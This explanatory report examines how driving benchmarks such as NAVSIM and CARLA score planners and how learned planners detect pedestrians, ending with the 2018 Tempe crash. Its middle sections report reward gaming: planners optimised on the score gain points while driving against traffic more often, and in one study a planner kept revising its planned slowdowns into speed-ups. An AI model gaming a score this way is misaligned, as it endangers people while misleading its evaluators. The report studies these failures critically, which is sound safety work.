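In 64 constructed scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, the Transformer policy stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian walked instead, the policy stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of the scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in 15%. The study counts passing behind as yielding, but it avoids a collision only if the pedestrian doesn't slow down or turn back. The simulated pedestrians never do, because they follow fixed paths. Across three sets of CARLA routes, each run three times, the Transformer hit one pedestrian, who had appeared on the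 road just ahead of it.

It is unclear how much the missing label contributed, because the reward gave the policy no reason to stop for somebody at the kerb, and it might have driven past even with the label. The team did test the effect of removing stop lines from the policy's inputs. In 63 scenes, two cars driven by copies of the same policy approached the same junction or roundabout, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Removing the stop lines changed which car yielded in only one scene, so the copies had learned to avoid each other in a way that depended little on the traffic code.

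Such habits can fail among other drivers. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another approached, and both braked and then stayed stopped. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports a more controlled test. Planners trained by self-play almost never caused collisions among other planners trained the same way, but they did worse among cars driven by a simple car-following rule. More training did not close the gap. The paper recommends random reward coefficients as a remedy, which the Tartu team had already used.

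CARLA's outlines for light poles extend over the lane, so the policy's inputs excluded poles and similar property, and the policy occasionally drove into them.

### The NAVSIM score

Many learned planners compete on a benchmark called NAVSIM, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, built from recordings of real traffic. A planner receives the sensor data for one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple model of a car follows the path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. This is a form of open-loop testing, because the planner cannot respond to what happens after it has chosen. In closed-loop testing, the system's actions change what it meets next. The score, from 0 to 1, is

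score = no at-fault collision × drivable area × (5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The whole score drops to zero if the car has an at-fault collision with a road user or leaves the drivable area. The time-to-collision term falls from 1 to 0 if, at any point, the car would crash within a set time by keeping its current speed and heading. *iPad* (2025), which presents a planner trained on these terms, gives that time as one second, in which a car at 40 km/h travels about 11 metres. The comfort term is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits.

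*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the benchmark scores progress by comparing the planner with a hand-written reference planner called PDM-Closed. The benchmark multiplies each planner's distance along the route by its collision and drivable-area terms, then divides the tested planner's result by the larger of the two. If neither result exceeds 5 metres, any plan without a disqualifying violation gets full progress. A stationary car therefore scores 0 for progress where the reference planner moves more than 5 metres, and 1 where it does not.

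| Plan | Collision term | Time-to-collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference distance with room to spare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches the reference distance, comes within one second of a crash | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Stops safely, reference moves more than 5 m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Stops safely, reference moves 5 m or less | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hits a static object, otherwise matches the reference distance | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 or 0.40 |
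| Hits a pedestrian, cyclist or car, at fault | 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |

All rows assume a smooth ride that stays on the road. Where the road ahead is open, rushing past someone with less than a second to spare scores the same as waiting. A plan that keeps a safe margin and makes even a little progress scores higher than either, so the tie matters only when the planner's only real options are to go or to stop.

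If completing the path scores 1, stopping scores 7/12 and an at-fault collision scores 0, a planner that maximises its expected score would go unless the chance of hitting a pedestrian exceeded 5/12, about 42%. This assumes that every attempt without a collision gets full marks. Marks lost for near misses would lower the threshold.

Dauner and colleagues call their weights reasonable and robust because the top three entries in their 2024 competition kept their ranks when all the terms had equal weight. That test shows the weights did not decide the contest, but it does not address how the score trades danger against delay, since equal weights would still leave the two tied, each with a score of two thirds.

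### Collisions that do not count

The score ignores some collisions that the benchmark does not consider the ego vehicle's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary. It also ignores certain collisions in which another vehicle hits it from behind. This is reasonable in NAVSIM because the other vehicles replay a recording and cannot brake, so one following the ego vehicle may drive straight through it when a real driver would have slowed down. Counting those collisions would penalize a planner for a defect of the simulation.

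The exemption also gives planners little reason to watch the road behind. Dauner and colleagues suspect that this is why a planner with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, against 84.0 for the best systems in the comparison, which also used all-round cameras or lidar. If a plan brakes sharply and a motorcyclist hits the car from behind, the plan loses at most the comfort points. The score counts only collisions judged to be the planner's fault, so it separates fault from harm, as do the blame-based safety rules that some planners follow.

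Hitting a static object sets the collision term to 0.5, while hitting a road user sets it to 0, so hitting an object is penalized less than hitting a person. The benchmark also applies the 0.5 to the distance travelled, so a planner that hits an object scores at most 0.40, below the 0.58 for stopping. Hitting any road user at any speed gives a score of 0, whether the planner scrapes a car or runs over a child.

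### Excused by the human driver

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which also sets the score to zero for running a red light and to half or zero for driving against traffic. It adds lane keeping and a second comfort term, so the weights now sum to 16. A plan that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test still gets the same score, 11/16, as a safe stop that makes no progress.

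The new version has a filter that excuses a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This keeps planners from losing points for reasonable driving, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, or for errors in the data, such as a badly drawn road edge that the human appears to cross. But the filter also applies to the time-to-collision test. If the recorded driver passed a cyclist with a time-to-collision of less than a second, a planner can do the same without penalty, and the published description does not require its violation to be as small as the human's. Cao and colleagues warn that the filter could hide important failures because human driving is not always a gold standard for safety.

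The filter has also made scores harder to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark results from code that predates a correction to the filter. *WA-JEPA* (2026) describes the corrected code, which recalculates the penalties and weighted terms after excusing what the human driver also did.

### CARLA's discounts

CARLA-based benchmarks use a driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for every infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light or driving too slowly. Unlike NAVSIM's score, this one penalizes hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a vehicle, though only slightly. The drive can also continue to earn points after either collision.

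A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes its route gets a driving score of 50. If a car hits nobody but stops permanently halfway, it scores at most 50, and if it stops any earlier, it ranks below the car that hit the pedestrian. Under the protocol that counts slow driving as an infraction, two slow-driving infractions multiply the score by 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, which lowers the score more than hitting one pedestrian does. The Bench2Drive protocol moves slow driving into a separate efficiency measure, which raises the driving score of the same planner, Hydra-NeXt, from 65.89 to 73.86.

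### When planners train on the score

The best planners now learn from these formulas, so the formulas matter more than if researchers used them only to compare finished systems. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one network to propose paths and another to predict each path's NAVSIM terms, then choose the path with the best predicted score. They reach 94.5 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. They warn that maximising an imperfect learned scorer directly can exploit its errors, so they restrain their training.

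Zhu and colleagues, from the University of North Texas and Toyota, asked whether higher scores still mean better driving once planners are optimised for them. The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction, so the researchers took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways into the wrong lane, keeping the speeds the same. In 42 matched pairs from 37 scenes, the shifted paths ran an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and the mean score changed by 0.000019. The researchers had selected pairs in which neither path caused a collision or left the road, to isolate the effect of driving direction. The score would have changed more if the shifted path had met an oncoming car within the four seconds.

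Next they compared planners before and after optimisation. After imitation learning, reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score raised the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905 on that score, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. The larger version changed in the same way. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so leaving driving direction out of the score allows compliance to decline but does not make a decline inevitable.

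Pass-or-fail scoring terms hide other changes. Plans failed the original comfort test in only 0.14% of cases, so passing it is almost no evidence of a smooth plan. The benchmark's controller also tracks jagged paths smoothly, which hides still more. Smoothing the zigzag plans of a planner called DiffusionDrive v2 removed at least 70% of the variation in heading but changed the mean score by less than 0.01.

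The closed-loop experiment tested whether the gains persist when the simulated car carries out its plans differently. In one condition, a controller steered a simple model of a car along each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it. The planners replanned every half-second in 288 scenes chosen for their difficulty. The table shows how optimisation changed each planner's mean score.

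| Planner | Controller and car model | Playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Optimisation raised the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 under playback, but lowered it from 66 to 27 with the controller. An earlier set of playback runs shows how the optimised planner was behaving. In 83% of its plans, the car would slow down during the half-second after the next update, so most of the plans would have looked prudent to an engineer who saw them one at a time. When that update came, however, the planner often replaced the slowdown with a higher speed. In 196 scenes, all seven successive revisions raised the planned speed, compared with one scene before optimisation.

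Qwen-Drive's training reward weights progress at 6, time-to-collision at 4 and comfort at 2. On these terms alone, full progress with a failed time-to-collision test earns 8/12 and a safe stop without progress earns 6/12, so the reward favours going where the benchmark's weights produce a tie. The reward also draws plans towards the recorded path, which may offset this preference. No one has tested whether the weights caused the speeding, and ReCogDrive's gains also reversed with the standard weights.

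A real car has mass and a controller, so it behaves more like the first condition than like playback, which suggests that the reversals are partly an artefact. They still show that the apparent benefit of optimisation can depend on software outside the planner. Zhu and colleagues have not identified which motions the controller filters out.

### Safer scores and better scores

Wang and colleagues, from Bosch, compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, which is closed-loop. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Of the individual NAVSIM terms, progress predicted the Bench2Drive driving score best, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.71 for the drivable-area term, 0.59 for time-to-collision and only 0.45 for the collision term.

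All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, and eight is a small sample. The result therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. Going by this result, though, a team that wants to climb both leaderboards would do best to work on the progress term.

Of the eight planners, SafeDrive had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision results, but it came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to caution, which they say incurs penalties for slow driving and timeouts. Their results fit that explanation poorly. The Bench2Drive protocol they used leaves slow driving out of the driving score, and the two planners that overtook SafeDrive in the ranking had made less progress than it did on NAVSIM.

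They recommend that NAVSIM add a penalty for slow driving. This would make the two benchmarks more alike, but it would also lower the score for waiting. If NAVSIM multiplied the score of a safe stop by CARLA's factor of 0.70, that score would fall from 0.58 to 0.41, and stopping would become the better choice only when the chance of hitting somebody exceeded 59%, rather than 42%.

### From one simulator to another

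Simulation is the right tool for finding these mechanisms because researchers can change one thing in a scene and keep everything else fixed. They can hide a stop line, move a path into the wrong lane or swap the controller, and see the effect. They can also run the wrong-way pairs, which no one could run on a public road.

Simulation also lets researchers separate some causes of failure that look alike from outside. Cao and colleagues gave a planner computer-generated views of its test scenes, and its score fell only slightly, from 62.3 with real images to 61.0. They then started it up to 2 metres to the side of where the human had driven, or further ahead or behind, and the score fell to 44.2. A measure of how well it recognised the road, pavements and vehicles hardly changed between the two generated sets. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from distributional shift in planning,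 because the car was in positions that human drivers rarely occupied, and little from perception errors.

These simulation results do not establish how often real vehicles do any of this. Cao and colleagues checked their benchmark against another simulator using 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89, but they do not claim that it correlates with performance on the road. In their version, other cars react to the ego vehicle, but pedestrians walk their recorded paths whatever it does. A planner that would frighten a pedestrian back onto the kerb therefore gets the same score as one that would let her cross. Gigaflow's simulated pedestrians do respond, but according to *SHRED* (2026), they move by the same equations as its vehicles, so they cannot step sideways or turn on the spot.

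None of these studies tested a commercial driving system, and no published evidence shows that a company's cars go around red lights through the oncoming lane. Companies do not publish their training rewards, so outsiders cannot check them for a similar gap. The Tartu researchers consider their policy unfit for real traffic. Its collision rate is still too high, and it has trained only with perfect knowledge of every object around it, including pedestrians hidden behind walls, whom a real car's sensors could not detect.

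## Tests of perception and imitation on unfamiliar people and scenes

Unlike the Tartu policy in its simulator, a real car has to detect pedestrians with its sensors. When it misses one, its planner treats the chance of hitting that person as zero, so the possible collision adds nothing to the path's penalty, however heavily the designers weighted harm to pedestrians.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing beside a parked van, and driving past without slowing carries a 1% chance of hitting her. If hitting her counts as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of driving on is 10 units. The delay from slowing counts as 2 units, so the planner slows. If the detector misses her, the planner calculates no expected harm from driving on and keeps its speed. The passengers avoid the delay and the pedestrian bears the 1% risk, even though the designers weighted her safety correctly. Multiplying that weight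 by 100 would raise the expected harm from 10 to 1,000 units when she is detected, but would leave it at zero when she is missed.

A system can also detect a person but misclassify her as something else, as an Uber test car did before it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The planner then has an object to avoid but may predict its path incorrectly.

### How sure a car should be before it brakes

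A car that brakes for every faint detection will brake for shadows and signs, and a car that waits for certainty will hit people. The best point between the two depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a detected object is a real person in the car's path, C_miss the cost of driving on when the person is real, and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. To keep the sum simple, assume that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing when the person is real. Driving on then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is cheaper when

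p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Braking threshold | False alarms per real person, exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 1/21 = 4.8% | 20 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1/1,001 = 0.1% | 1,000 |

When the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm. A false alarm jolts the passengers, and the driver behind may run into the car. Regulators have investigated false braking on real roads because of this danger. The right ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm therefore depends on the traffic. If a motorcyclist close behind makes a false alarm ten times as harmful, the ratio falls from 1,000:1 to 100:1 and the threshold rises to 1%.

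An ego-only planner would set the threshold far higher. If hitting a pedestrian is half as bad for the car's occupants as a needless emergency stop, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.5), so the planner would brake only when it estimates at least a 67% probability that somebody is there.

If an object's confidence score is below the detection threshold, the planner never receives it, so a low braking threshold has no effect. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how the detection threshold affects eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in camera images from 31 European cities. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians that four of the detectors missed at each threshold.

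| Detector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| F2DNet | 3.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| YOLOv12-S, without pedestrian training | 5.9 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 62.0 |
| ALFNet | 7.2 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 60.6 |

Raising the confidence cut-off removes detections, which reduces the false alarms that passengers notice. For YOLOv12-S, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 also triples the number of missed people. Confidence scores are not probabilities, and the same cut-off gives different results across detectors. At 0.5, ALFNet misses more than five times as many people as Cascade R-CNN, so an engineer who puts raw scores into the braking formula will get a different level of protection from each detector.

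### Children, skin tone and darkness

Some groups of people are harder to detect than others. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, using labels for each person's apparent age, gender or skin tone. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, which left out the hardest cases.

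The revised version of the study, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports that the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. All eight detectors did worse on children. The sample contained only 591 children and 19,524 adults, but the gap barely changed when the researchers discarded up to four fifths of the adults. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found that older detectors were clearly worse on children.

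Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, because children and missed pedestrians both tend to occupy small areas of the image. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away appears as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. If height in the image were all that mattered, a car travelling at 40 km/h would detect the child about 0.9 seconds later than the adult. Adding more children to the training data might help, but a child would still occupy fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

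The skin-tone result did not hold up. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reported that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin in the BDD100K driving dataset, and that neither time of day nor hidden body parts explained the difference. The first version of Li and colleagues' study, using skin-tone labels for the same dataset, found that detectors missed 38.58% of dark-skinned people and 31.05% of light-skinned people. King's College London publicised this gap of about 7.5 percentage points in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

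Almost all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Both missed 38.78% of dark-skinned people, but they missed 8% and 11% of light-skinned people, respectively. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. In the revised version, the overall gap is 0.44 points and not statistically significant. The remaining differences do not consistently favor either group. In dry weather, RetinaNet missed 6.56% of light-skinned people and 3.81% of dark-skinned people, while CSP missed 53.05% of light-skinned people and 57.02% of dark-skinned people. The first version also reported that low contrast widened the gap, but in the revised tables the average gap is at most 0.8 points at every contrast level.

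The press release also quotes one of the researchers, Jie Zhang, as "quite sure" that manufacturers have the same problem, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. The study did not test any manufacturer's software. Her inference is more plausible for children, whose small size makes them harder for any camera to detect, than for skin tone, where the revised study did not find a gap.

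Darkness raised miss rates for both adults and children. Four of the detectors, all designed specifically for pedestrians, have the same overall miss rates for children in both versions of the study. In the first version's day and night tables, these four missed an average of 29.5% of adults by day and 62.7% at night, compared with 49.3% and 80.3% of children. They were more likely to miss an adult at night than a child by day. One likely reason for the higher miss rates at night is distributional shift, since CityPersons, a standard training set for such detectors, contains only daytime images.

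The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults was about the same in rain (21.57 percentage points) as in dry weather (21.28). The study suggests that rain may reduce age bias, because three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap, but a gap can lose significance without shrinking when the sample is small. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain sample contained about 20 children, too few to establish much about any single detector.

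All these figures count misses in single images, whereas a car processes many images of the same person. Misses are not independent across those images, because a small child stays small and a dark street stays dark from one image to the next. If they were independent, a detector that overlooks 44% of children would miss the same child in ten consecutive images less than once in 3,000 encounters. The figures are therefore better evidence about who is harder to detect than about how often a car would hit anyone.

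### Hidden legs, wheelchairs and people on the ground

Khoshkdahan and colleagues included the partly hidden people whom the fairness study left out. At a cut-off of 0.25, the eight detectors missed an average of 22.5% of all pedestrians. Hiding a joint in the lower body added about 21 percentage points to the miss rate, compared with 12 points for the upper body and 5 for the head. A parked car often hides the lower body of a person stepping out from behind it. The detectors also differed widely, with a hidden left ankle adding 6 points for Cascade R-CNN and 33 for YOLOv12-X.

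Posture had smaller effects. Detectors missed people with straight, closed legs 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people in side view, who are often crossing the road, 3 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the larger figures, which are usually nearer the car, and found that every difference was in the same direction.

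There is less evidence about wheelchair users and people lying on the road, and much of it comes from outside driving. In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Aly and ElAarag (2026) compared five detectors on a dataset of vulnerable pedestrians, for use in traffic signals that give slow walkers more time to cross. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the whole signal system with realistic detection failures. These simulations come closer to measuring harm than a miss rate does, but they model a detector that views one crossing from a fixed position, unlike a detector on a car.

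*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes a dataset recorded in orchards for farm machinery. It uses a mannequin to represent people falling or already lying in the machine's path, because posing real people there would have been dangerous. Grass and weeds hid much of the mannequin. Huang (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, found that most pedestrian datasets show people walking normally on pavements, and used a game engine to generate images of rarer and more dangerous scenes. Both papers explain why training data lacks people in these situations, but they are too old to show how well current cars detect them.

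### Small errors that add up

Even with perfect perception, a policy that learns by imitation can drift into positions that few recordings cover, and its errors then grow.

If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps and always recovers immediately, the expected number of bad steps is ε × T. In the worst case it never recovers, so every step after a mistake is also bad, and the expected number is roughly ε × T² / 2. With ten steps a second and one mistake in 10,000 steps, a one-minute drive has 0.06 expected bad steps with immediate recovery and about 18 with none. Real policies fall between these extremes, depending on how well they recover.

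DAgger, an established remedy, lets the learner drive, asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Cao and colleagues still found the problem when they started a planner slightly away from the human driver's position.

### Cues that accompany good driving

A policy trained by imitation can also learn the wrong cause for an action. For example, the recordings might include the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The lamp predicts braking better than anything on the road, so a policy can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the lamp is on. When the policy drives, nobody presses the pedal, so the lamp stays dark and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. Without the dashboard in its input, the policy would have had to learn when to brake from what was on the road.

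de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that giving a policy more information can make it drive worse in this way. They found the effect in standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Their remedy tests possible causes by letting the policy act or by asking an expert, and they compared it with DAgger. It was hard to scale, because the number of possible causal structures grows exponentially with the number of features.

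*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had inserted the misleading cue by hand in their simplified tasks. A similar cue occurs naturally whenever a policy receives a history of recent observations, because a driver's next action usually resembles the last one. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the policy acts ten times a second, repeating the previous action is correct about 299 times out of 300 and wrong only when the car should move off. Repeating the previous action is dangerous when somebody steps into the road, because the driver must then change what they are doing. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls the driving version the inertia problem and proposes a method for reducing it.

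Systems that learn by imitation can also copy prejudice. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language models, including some that also process images, on decisions about whether to yield to pedestrians. Human drivers show racial and gender biases in these decisions, and the results indicate that the models can reproduce them. Better detection would not correct such a bias, because it affects whether the vehicle yields to a pedestrian it has already detected.

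### Driving models on altered routes

Current driving models still depend on misleading cues. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) ran seven learned models in closed loop on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other keeps the same road and traffic but changes one thing, such as the appearance of an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of routes each model drove successfully.

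| Model | Main input | Standard routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 |
| Orion (vision-language) | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo (vision-language) | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 |

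Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the standard routes. A hand-written planner with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, which shows that they can be driven. Its score can't be fairly compared with the others, because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenes.

In one scenario, a small group of people walks along the lane ahead of the car. The models often followed too closely and hit the group when it paused. SimLingo fell from 98.5 to 19.7 on a 100-point measure combining driving score and success rate, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its language output often described a car or cyclist that was not there, which suggests it was applying a familiar pattern for following vehicles.

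Removing objects from construction sites showed which cues the models relied on. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning in place, even though the model received the exact position of every object. The models had apparently learned to change lanes when certain objects were present, but not that a car cannot drive through obstacles. The same association can cause unnecessary swerves. PlanT 2.0 put other vehicles at risk by making a wide evasive move around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its path.

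The models did better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar. In those scenarios, the four strongest lost an average of 7.2% on the combined measure. When animals replaced pedestrians, the two models with object detectors responded better to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD tended to place its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs. This fits the finding that hidden legs hurt detection most. The animal test doesn't show how the models would respond to a person lying on the road, who also has a low, flat outline.

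Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. Other papers have begun to use the benchmark, including *BLUE* (2026), which presents a driving model that combines vision and language.

Camera noise is a different kind of shift. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a method that adjusts a model while it drives. Under heavy noise, the method raised the driving scores of all five models tested. However, the closed-loop test used only ten routes, and where several configurations were available, the paper reports the one that scored highest after adaptation. In a separate analysis of path errors, adaptation made some scenes worse, so a car would also need a way to detect when to switch it off. Alternatively, a car could slow down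 when it recognises an unfamiliar scene.

### What lidar and radar would change

Most of the detector results above come from single camera images. Waymo and other robotaxi companies also use lidar and radar, so they can reasonably object that camera-only miss rates are weak evidence about their vehicles. The objection is strong for lighting. Lidar supplies its own light and radar needs none, so darkness should affect a combined system much less than it affected these detectors.

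The extra sensors help less with small or hidden people. A child reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult at the same distance, and a parked van blocks both laser beams and a camera's view. Detectors that use these sensors also need training data. *DROW* (2016) presents a laser-based detector for robots. It located wheelchairs well but often mistook walking frames for wheelchairs, probably because its training data contained more wheelchairs. When it detected a walking frame, it still located it accurately, which might be enough for a planner that only needs to avoid collisions.

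Fail2Drive tests the objection more directly. TransFuser++, the only model with lidar, had the highest success rate on the altered routes, so the sensor may well have helped. But the model failed to register some obstacles that were clearly visible in the lidar data, and it drove into a wall printed with a picture of a road. In another case it detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0 was given the true position of every object, which is better information than any sensor provides, yet its success rate fell more than any other model's. Better perception cannot fix a planner that has learned the wrong response. A separate safety check that stops the car for any solid object might catch such errors, but the benchmark did not test a commercial system with one.

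The closest evidence from vehicles on sale concerns automatic emergency braking, which assists a human driver. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports tests with a pedestrian dummy. At night, the cars avoided hitting it in 60% of tests, compared with none in 2019, though results varied by model. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) explains that the tests repeated the earlier procedure so that the night results would be comparable. High-visibility clothing did not worsen results by day. At night it helped some cars avoid the dummy but caused others to lose track of it completely, so a reflective jacket that makes a road worker more noticeable to drivers could make some cars' braking systems less likely to detect him.

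## Investigations of crashes with pedestrians

Detector tests show which people a camera is likely to miss, but not how a complete vehicle comes to hit one of them. After a serious crash, investigators can often use the vehicle's logs to trace what its software detected, predicted and decided. In Tempe in 2018, the software tracked a woman for more than five seconds without braking for her. In San Francisco in 2023, a car kept driving with a woman underneath it. In Santa Monica in 2026, a car braked hard for a child, and the dispute is about how fast it should have been going before it braked.

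### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates crashes without assigning blame. The report's timeline comes from the vehicle's data.

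| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
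| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Starts a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The SUV began to slow slightly 1.5 seconds before impact because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. It hit her at 39 mph.

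The SUV was 350 feet (107 metres) away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. Stopping from the speed it was travelling takes about 40 metres, even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, so the SUV had ample room to stop.

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its recent positions with a typical goal for its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, so the software kept treating her as a new object that was standing still. When a class lasted long enough for several positions to accumulate, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in the SUV's path. She was walking at roughly 1.5 metres a second,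 so two positions a second apart would have shown her crossing the road, whatever class she was assigned.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path to the right of an object the system had classified as stationary. The object was Herzberg, who was walking from left to right, into that path. Within 0.3 seconds, the SUV could no longer get around her.

The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB concludes that the design did not account for jaywalkers. It also notes that the software might have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if it had kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never did this with Herzberg. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its trainers had operators practise with motorised dummies that stepped into the road at such places, and operators told investigators that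 they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

### The rule for emergency braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. This was a crude way to handle uncertainty about whether the car should brake. Uber said it had added the pause because false alarms could cause violent and needless manoeuvres.

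After the pause, the software braked at its maximum permitted rate only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The rule placed no value on reducing the speed at which the car hit somebody, much like the published reward functions that apply the same penalty to a collision at any speed.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the pause and the jerk limit raised the impact speed. When the emergency began, the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking at once within its limits, it would still have hit her, but at about 31 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit kept the brakes from reaching full force for more than a second. Braking at once under the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

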